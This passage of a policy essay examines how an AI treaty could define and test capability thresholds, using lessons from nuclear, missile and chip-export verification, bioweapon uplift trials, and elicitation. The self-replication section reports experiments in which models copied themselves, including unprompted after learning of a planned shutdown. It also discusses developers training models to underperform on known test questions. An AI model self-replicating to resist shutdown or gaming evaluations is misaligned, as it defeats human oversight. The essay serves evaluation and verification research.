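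Seismologists can also reduce random error in yield estimates by combining independent methods. If each of *Z* methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is e^(ln *K* / √*Z*), so two methods with a factor of two give about 1.6 and three give about 1.5. Combining methods does not remove a bias that all the readings share. The Office of Technology Assessment said the most important single step towards better estimates was to calibrate the test sites by measuring explosions of known yield there.

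The treaty provided for calibration only after ratification, when each side would hand over data, including yields, for two tests from each geologically distinct area. The US Senate held off on approving the treaty partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988. Many experts also doubted the value of such data, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

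The Reagan administration wanted to measure on site instead, with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the technique was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. That accuracy depended on careful preparation, since a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

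In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to put the United States over the limit. Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured it at 140. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the limit, which it may well have done, but this meant asking for an allowance for measurement error that Washington had refused Moscow for years.

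In June 1990 the governments replaced the treaty's protocols with new ones that provided for both seismic and on-site measurement, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment for the treaty's ratification. Van der Vink and Paine give more weight to politics, arguing that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the measurement problem to delay further limits. They quote a former Pentagon official who described such a strategy. Both had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a ban. Still, technical difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the failure to use a correction that American scientists had already accepted. Better measurement removed the best argument against ratifying, but it couldn't have persuaded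 a government that didn't want the treaty.

### Missile defences tested "in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both countries had defences against aircraft, and each worried that the other would secretly upgrade them to stop missiles. Article VI therefore prohibited giving other systems the capability to counter strategic missiles, and separately prohibited testing them "in an ABM mode". Each country could observe the other's tests with radar and satellites, but not a capability that had never been tested.

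The treaty did not define an ABM mode. In the mid-1970s the US complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had been tracking strategic missiles in flight, and the activity stopped. The parties agreed on a confidential definition in 1978. The definition didn't settle what to do about defences against shorter-range missiles, which became a priority for the US after Iraq fired Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. A defence that can stop a fast medium-range missile may also have some ability to stop a strategic one.

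After four years of talks, the US, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements in September 1997 to separate the missile defences that the ABM Treaty allowed from those it restricted. The agreements allowed defences with interceptors no faster than 3 km per second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. Faster interceptors had to respect the same limits on test targets, but the parties could not agree that this was enough to make them legal, so each government would judge whether its own complied with the treaty. The agreements never entered into force, and the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

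The demarcation relied on speeds that both sides could observe from outside. Its weakness was that an interceptor could be capable of hitting faster targets than any it had been tested against. The parties could live with this because a general would be reluctant to rely on an untested defence to protect a city, and because testing one in secret was very hard.

Neither condition holds for AI. A user can try a model on a dangerous task in private, at little cost, and try again if it fails. A clause that covered only models *shown* to have a capability would also give developers a reason not to test for it, unless the clause required testing.

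### One missile with two ranges

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Article VII defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which it had been tested, and that of a new cruise missile as the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel.

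The rule for cruise missiles was precise and sensible, but a rival could not apply it without knowing the missile's engine and fuel supply. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty let the parties use a fixed test launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. By Coats's account, Russia developed a banned missile through two sets of tests that could each look legal.

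Russia denied that the missile exceeded the range limit. In January 2019 its defence ministry displayed what it said was the missile's canister and gave the maximum range as 480 km. It said a heavier warhead gave the missile a slightly shorter range than the 9M728, an older, permitted missile. American officials did not attend and argued that nobody could learn a missile's range by looking at it on display. The CSIS profile lists the Iskander launcher as able to fire both missiles, so counting launchers would not have helped much either.

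The parties had a definition but no shared way to apply it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, and much of the American evidence was secret. NATO governments accepted the American finding, but outsiders had to decide which government to believe. Nobody fixed this problem, and the treaty ended when the US withdrew in August 2019.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way. A developer might report that its model is below the threshold while a foreign intelligence service concludes that it is above, with neither willing to show the other its evidence. To settle the dispute, they would need a test that both had agreed to accept and access to the model to run it, rather than a better-worded definition.

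### Computers and chips

For most of the 1990s, the US limited exports of powerful computers by their "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this figure with a formula from the specifications of a computer's processors, without running a test, and compared the result with the limit for the buyer's country.

In 1996 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By 2002 it was 190,000 for both. The limit for military buyers had doubled about every eleven months on average. The government kept raising the number because ordinary business machines kept reaching it. Customers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than the single machine they were not allowed to buy.

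In 2006 the US replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", a measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted. Wassenaar is a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and technologies with military uses. The new formula counted calculations on high-precision numbers and gave more weight to processors built for scientific work. A shared list means that each government doesn't have to invent its own measure, but Wassenaar decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the lists. If a treaty required every party's consent to change its thresholds, any party could block a change.

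The US returned to performance limits in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second.

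In October 2023 the US dropped the condition on link speed and added a measure of processing power per square millimetre of chip, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The rule did not limit memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, and the H20 has faster memory than the much more powerful H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. By that summer the government had agreed to grant such licences.

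*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law on this kind of problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The export Iskander suggests that designing to a limit does little harm if the limit measures the danger itself. Range is a large part of what makes a missile dangerous, so a missile designed to fall short of the limit is less dangerous. Designing to the limit can defeat the rule if it measures a stand-in, such as link speed, which was only one part of a chip's usefulness for AI. Nvidia could reduce link speed while leaving the processing power alone.

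### Applying this to AI models

A clause that names a capability but no test conditions leaves about the same gap as the MTCR's text before 2002. A developer could openly choose a weak harness, just as France and the United Kingdom openly chose sea level for calculating a missile's range. The agreement should therefore specify the measuring method, most conveniently in a technical annex. The annex could set the tools and the number of attempts, and borrow the MTCR's rule on outside constraints so that testers disregard a daily cap on messages or a filter on the company's website.

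*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check, and how the United States and China might do verification research that both would trust. The Joint Verification Experiment suggests an inexpensive way to start. American and Chinese testers could each run their own tests on the same openly available models and compare scores, as chemical-weapons laboratories do with samples of known content. If one side's scores were always lower, the testers would have found a bias before it led to an accusation.

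Such a bias is likely because American testers have the most practice with American models, and their instructions and software may not suit a Chinese one. The error would probably run opposite to the seismic one, since badly fitted software makes a rival's model look weaker than it is. Calibration should also come before ratification. The test ban treaty put it afterwards, and both sides then went more than a decade without the data that might have settled the argument.

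Two smaller ideas from nuclear testing limits are worth copying. Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so the test ban treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. AI developers also cannot predict a model's abilities exactly, so a treaty could treat a developer that reports an unexpected result differently from one that hides it. The Office of Technology Assessment also suggested starting with a threshold that existing methods could monitor with confidence, building a monitoring network good enough for a stricter one, and tightening the limit as experience grew. This approach would suit AI testing well, provided the first threshold is low enough to cover at least some dangerous models.

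Developers will design models to the limit too. A developer might remove biological data from the training material until the model scores just below the threshold. The treaty has worked if the model has become less useful to a weapon-maker. But if the developer has only trained it to do badly on test questions the developer already knows, the result is closer to the A800. Keeping some of the questions secret makes that kind of training harder.

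More basically, the comparison with missiles fails because nobody can calculate the best way to use a model, so testers have to search for it. Engineers can calculate a missile's most efficient flight from its engine, fuel, weight and shape, which is why the MTCR can require everyone to assume that flight when calculating range. The range then stays the same until someone rebuilds the missile.

Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers who work harder mostly find more ability. Seismic estimates of an explosion's yield, by contrast, can be too high or too low. A capability result can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights, if someone builds better tools around the model or finds a better way to prompt it. The parties would therefore need a right to retest the same model.

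## Turning a named danger into a threshold that can be tested

The missile regime took fifteen years to explain how to calculate range, even though range is a physical distance. Drafters of an AI agreement start with vaguer terms. A ban on any model that "substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts" to make a weapon does not specify what the barrier is, what unit to measure it in, or the starting point from which to measure the reduction.

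Turning a named danger into a test takes six steps. Each step makes the clause easier to apply but leaves some of the original danger uncovered.

1. **Name the harm.** Suppose it is mass death from a deliberately spread disease. Ideally the clause would limit the probability of that harm, as aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have accident records to work from, and for advanced AI nobody does, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. Drafters use capability instead, and so ignore how many people want to cause the harm and what else might stop them.
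2. **Describe the actor and the path to harm.** A student working alone needs different help from a state laboratory. A clause written around the student misses a model that is useless to students but saves the laboratory five years.
3. **Choose tasks that stand for the hard steps.** Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. They use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks chosen on the assumption that people who succeed at them could also do the dangerous one. Any step without a task drops out of the test.
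4. **Choose a measure and a comparison group.** People can already learn a great deal from a search engine, so the clause must specify what the people without the model may use. If testers count only finished tasks, they miss time saved.
5. **Set the level.** Evidence can show how much help a model gives, but the parties have to decide how much is too much. Models just below the level escape.
6. **Fix the test conditions.** These include the time allowed, the tools, the users' training and whether the safeguards are on. The result holds only for those conditions, and real users may do better.

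### Three proxies for one danger

If the named danger is a student using a model's help to use a known disease as a weapon, testers could give the model an exam, ask a student to write a plan with its help, or watch a student work in a laboratory. The exam is the cheapest test, but the laboratory work is closest to what the student would do to cause harm.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses exams among other tests. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions a set of virology questions used in evaluating whether the models can help with known weapons. Current models' exam results look alarming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, asks models how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the best models score almost 90% higher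 than human experts on these questions.

AISI also had people without a scientific background write plans for laboratory work with viruses. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

A clause has to specify whether its threshold applies to odds or success rates, because the two can give different results. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with the model, which is 2.7 times the success rate. If 60% of the internet group did, the same odds ratio would mean 88% with the model, which is about 1.5 times the success rate. A threshold of "double" would cover the model in both cases if it applied to odds, but only in the first case if it applied to success rates.

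*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public laboratory evidence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

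Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

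Models that beat experts in an exam gave students little help at the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because novices could not tell when an answer was wrong or work out what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some of this may change as people get used to the tools. AISI reports that novices in its unpublished laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they used the model more, but Hong and colleagues found no such link.

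The exam, the written plan and the laboratory trial used different models and different people, so their results do not contradict each other. But a threshold based on the exam would cover most leading models, while one based on the laboratory trial might cover none.

### One trial, several verdicts

Even after drafters choose a laboratory trial, the wording of the clause can reverse its result. Each row of this table applies a plausible wording to the data from Hong and colleagues.

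| The agreement covers models that ... | Relevant result | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| raise the share of novices who finish the core sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No |
| help novices to get further | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Yes |
| more likely than not give some help on a typical task | 85.5% probability | Yes |
| have been shown to double success on a typical task | Best estimate 1.42 | No |
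| have not been shown to fall short of doubling it | Interval reaches 2.62 | Yes |
| triple success on a typical task | Interval stops at 2.62 | No |

A government whose company built the model would quote the first row, and a rival government would quote the second, both accurately. "Substantially lowers the barrier" could mean either, since a model that helps people get started lowers a barrier even if nobody finishes. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful help.

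The fourth and fifth rows differ only in who bears the burden of proof. With a small trial, that matters more than the threshold level. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

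*n* ≈ 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, testers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. For a task that 30% of people can do unaided, they would need about 31.

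Tasks can also be too easy. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.8, so no model could have doubled the success rate on that task. Drafters who set the threshold at double the comparison group's success rate must also choose tasks that most of that group fail.

The comparison group also needs a definition that will last. Hong and colleagues blocked even the AI summaries that ordinary internet users now see in search results. A fixed comparison with the internet alone catches gradual increases that could be missed by comparing each new model with the AI people already have, although the second comparison might seem more realistic. Suppose each model makes novices 1.3 times as successful as the model before it. After three models, novices would be 2.2 times as successful as they were with no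 AI, but no single model would have come close to doubling their success.

Two features of the trial would have to change before a treaty could use it. First, a treaty has to decide about one model at a time, but the results do not show which model helped, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models and two newer models became available in the trial's last few weeks. Second, the models are from mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

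Requiring this kind of proof could also mean that governments never act. Several participants made this argument about industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" at the London meeting that The Future Society recorded. They were discussing psychological manipulation, but the worry applies to weapons too. A trial with 500 people takes months, and a company could release the model in the meantime. The fifth wording in the table addresses this problem because the agreement would cover the model until a trial cleared it.

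### Anthropic's two grades of weapons help

A single threshold for "weapons assistance" does not distinguish between helping a student and helping a team of specialists. Anthropic separates the two in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The policy's lower level, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons and much greater expertise.

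A treaty could usefully copy this split, because each level names an actor and a type of weapon and can carry its own duties. But "significantly" is as imprecise as "substantially". Anthropic deals with this by taking precautions without a firm finding. In July 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. A company can act on suspicion alone, but a government that has to restrict its own industry will want to know what would count as proof.

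The choice of verb can greatly change what a threshold requires, as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold shows. In late May 2026 Anthropic replaced wording about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the new text requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

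Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the old threshold, although the old wording was "moderately resourced". A model with that ability can still fall well short of the new threshold, because a model can help a specialist long before it can replace one. Anthropic may always have meant replacement, but under a treaty the other parties would expect a say in whether such a change was only a clarification.

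CB-2 is also harder to test than CB-1, because a CB-1 trial needs students, while a CB-2 trial needs some of the few people whose expertise the model might replace. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much Anthropic's judgement on a later model depended on labour-intensive evaluations. It would make sense for a treaty to write the CB-1 threshold first.

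### What counts as replication

Researchers have reported opposite headline results on autonomous replication, even though it seems easier to define because a copy is either running at the end of the test or not.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could replicate themselves. They put two openly published models in a harness with access to a command line and told each to replicate itself on the local device. They counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The system built on Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen in nine of ten.

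The same researchers then ran a larger study of 32 models, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). This time the copy had to run on a separate virtual machine. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one built on a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The systems had to plan the work and find missing software themselves, but the researchers supplied the login details and the target machine.

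AISI tests the separate skills a model would need in order to copy itself across the internet, with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. Some involve passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

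An average across separate skills can overstate a model's chance of completing the whole task. A model might succeed 90% of the time at getting money, 90% at getting a computer, 30% at installing itself there and 20% at staying, for an average of 57.5%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four in one attempt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 5%. A model that can retry failed steps would do better, so its true chance also depends on how much a failure sets it back and whether anyone is watching.

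The two groups also found that models struggled with different steps. The models AISI tested were best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The systems tested at Fudan often managed to install themselves, on a machine the researchers had prepared. Pan and colleagues think earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed to draw out the models' full ability, which may partly explain the difference. Differences in what each group required for a model to "replicate" probably explain more of it.

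AISI and the Fudan researchers also differ on whether the model is told to copy itself. AISI's report describes self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt, and AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. In the main Fudan experiments, the researchers told the model to replicate. But Pan and colleagues also report successes without explicit instructions, in a scenario they built so that a system doing other work would learn that humans planned to shut it down.

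The IDAIS red line forbids any system that can copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Testers can check whether a model needs assistance by withholding it. Withholding approval would not test ability, because a model that can copy itself on request can also do so unasked. A capability clause should therefore let testers tell the model to copy itself, and a separate rule on behaviour should cover spontaneous copying.

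Drafters then have to choose how many of the steps to require. If a model only has to copy itself onto a prepared machine, the clause covers small models that anyone could download in 2024 and that no government can recall. Requiring full success on the open internet would describe the danger much better, but testers cannot safely or legally let a model try it, and a treaty that applied only after this had happened would be too late.

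The most workable option is to test the whole chain of self-replication in a simulated network. The model would start without money or a second computer, and its copy would have to survive attempts to remove it. Good results on the individual skills could trigger more frequent testing. The annex should also specify whether the model starts with a copy of its own weights. Pan and colleagues chose open models because a system that relies on a company's servers stops working when the company switches them off. A closed model would first have to steal its weights, but a thief could steal them for it, so testers should assume that the weights are available.

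### A specimen clause for biological weapons

This draft covers the lower grade of weapons help. It combines a cheap written test with a laboratory trial.

An agreement could cover any model that gives untrained people serious help in making a known biological weapon, and use a laboratory trial to define serious help. Untrained people would be adults with no more than two weeks of practical experience in a biology laboratory. Testers would randomly assign them to two groups. One would use only the model under test, with its safeguards switched off and after training in its use, and the other would use the internet without AI. Both groups would attempt the tasks listed in an annex, which are harmless laboratory tasks that stand for the hardest steps. About three in ten people can complete each one without AI. The model would give serious help if the share of its group that completes a task,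 averaged over all the tasks, is at least twice the share in the internet group. Once a model reaches a screening score on a written test, the parties would have to treat it as covered until a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that its help falls below that threshold. They would set the screening score by running both the written test and the laboratory trial on the same models.

| Phrase | Choice it settles | Effect of choosing otherwise |
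|---|---|---|
| "untrained people" | The actor. The two-week limit follows Hong and colleagues. | A clause about experts would need expert participants. |
| "known" | The weapon | Including new weapons would mix two very different tests. |
| "complete the tasks" | Finished laboratory work | Counting partial progress would cover more models. |
| "at least twice as often" | The level, as a ratio of success rates | A ratio of odds would cover more models. |
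| "the internet without AI" | A fixed comparison group | Comparing with older models would let help build up unnoticed. |
| "until a trial shows" | The developer bears the burden of proof | An untested model would escape. |
| "three in ten" | Tasks with room for a doubling | Harder tasks would need far more participants. |
| "only the model under test" | One verdict for each model | A mixture of models would leave the responsible one unknown. |
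| "safeguards switched off" | Capability, whatever the model normally refuses | A model that refuses would escape until somebody broke its safeguards. |
| "running both" | Calibration of the cheap test against the expensive one | The screening score would be a guess. |

The annex would still need rules on how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance, and the parties would have to keep part of the task list secret.

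No experiment can justify setting the threshold at a doubling of people's success rate. If *N* people a year try to make a weapon and each succeeds with probability *p*, a model that multiplies that probability by *u* raises the expected number of attacks from *Np* to *Npu*. A trial estimates *u* for harmless tasks, but it cannot measure *p* or show whether a helpful model would increase *N* by leading more people to try.

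The screening score is the weakest part of the draft because it works only if models that do better on the written test also help people more in the laboratory. The parties would have to run several trials to find out whether this is true. Meanwhile, paragraph 3 would keep many models covered. If a trial of a single model gave the same interval Hong and colleagues found, that model would stay covered, because the interval's upper end, 2.62, is above two. Its developer could then pay for a larger trial.

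## Drawing out what a model can do

A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has shown that it can do that task, but a failure may only mean that the test was weak. Testers can therefore be much surer that a model is above a capability threshold than that it is below one.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing the model's best possible performance. Testers usually find out about a gap when somebody else gets better results from the same model. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. Researchers at Meta had reported a 5% success rate on one type of hacking task, and Google's Project Zero team reached 100% with straightforward changes to the harness.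 GPT-4o had scored at most 40% on another set of hacking tasks until Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues got 92% out of it after five weeks' work, which would have taken it past a 50% threshold without any change to its weights.

### The number of attempts

AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

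Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 30%. Testers who stop after three attempts have a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only failures and missing the ability. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

Testers who see only failures can work out how high the true rate might still be. If a model fails all *n* attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

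*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers need 59 straight failures to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Small success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If testers make ten attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten will fail and the testers will report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the model fails every time because it lacks a tool it needs, testers learn no more from 300 attempts than from one.

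Extra attempts help only people who can recognise a success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and counted the best one. This raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten conflicting laboratory protocols often can't tell which is right, a problem Hong and colleagues saw in their trial. Counting the best of many attempts therefore makes sense for a hacking threshold but could overstate the help a novice gets with biology.

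AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, three more than the first checkpoint. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the first checkpoint had failed, in 3 of 10. Better elicitation probably does not explain the improvement, since AISI was testing a different version of the model. Luck may explain some of it, because two equally capable models with nine successes between them on The Last Ones would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

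Epoch AI noted that using the name Mythos Preview for different versions of the model caused confusion. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and they were right about the earlier version. A treaty finding should therefore identify the exact version tested.

### Prompts, tools and memory

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing how hard the model thinks. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's leading model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The standard harness's best score was the 62.7% at the maximum setting, while the second harness's best was 99.9%, at a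 different setting. The second harness also cost less to run at the maximum setting, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained two months earlier how this can happen. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

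ARC Prize reasonably used a plain harness to compare every company's models under the same conditions. But a capability clause is meant to capture what a model can do when somebody uses it well, so the higher score is the relevant one. People also confuse the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

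A harness can also suit one test and fail on another. Petrov and Volkov entered an AI hacking agent in two public competitions in March 2025. It solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first, which needed no contact with other machines. In the second it solved 5 of 62, while another team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the 62 challenges required the agent to interact with outside machines, which Petrov and Volkov's harness wasn't designed to do.

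The time spent building a harness is also a poor guide to its quality. One entrant in the first competition spent 17 hours on his agent, partly on prompts that stopped the model from guessing and made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy. Another team spent about 500 hours on its harness, and both solved 19 challenges. Requiring testers to spend a certain number of hours on elicitation would therefore do little to ensure that they do it well.

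### Computing time

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write during an attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. McFadyen and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, raised this limit on five public tests and measured the average gain across six models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
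|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on them. HealthBench scores hardly rose even with more than 600 times the usual limit, so more computing time does not help with everything.

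Allowing a model more tokens helps it a great deal with hacking. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have reported that all of these models failed. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they succeed as often at tasks that take 14 hours. If a treaty covered models that could do eight-hour tasks, its testers could put the same model on either side of the threshold by changing the token limit.

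Researchers disagree about where the gains end. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers the two simulated attacks, also reports no plateau. But in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it covers. The type of task may explain much of the difference. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

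Money is not the main obstacle to generous limits, at least for short tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and no more than $60 for any attempt. At the average price, 59 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main hacking suite would cost about $42,000. Longer tasks are much more expensive, because the number of tokens needed grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens.

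### Further training and safeguards

Testers who can only send a model messages can't find out how it would perform after further training. Someone who has the weights can train the model on examples of the dangerous task, or train it to stop refusing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that effective tests may need this kind of access, or access to the model's internal workings. Developers' own policies include little about the effects of further training. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from other high-risk industries. Seven got 10% or less for describing how changes made after a model's initial training, such as further training or better tools, would affect their assessments.

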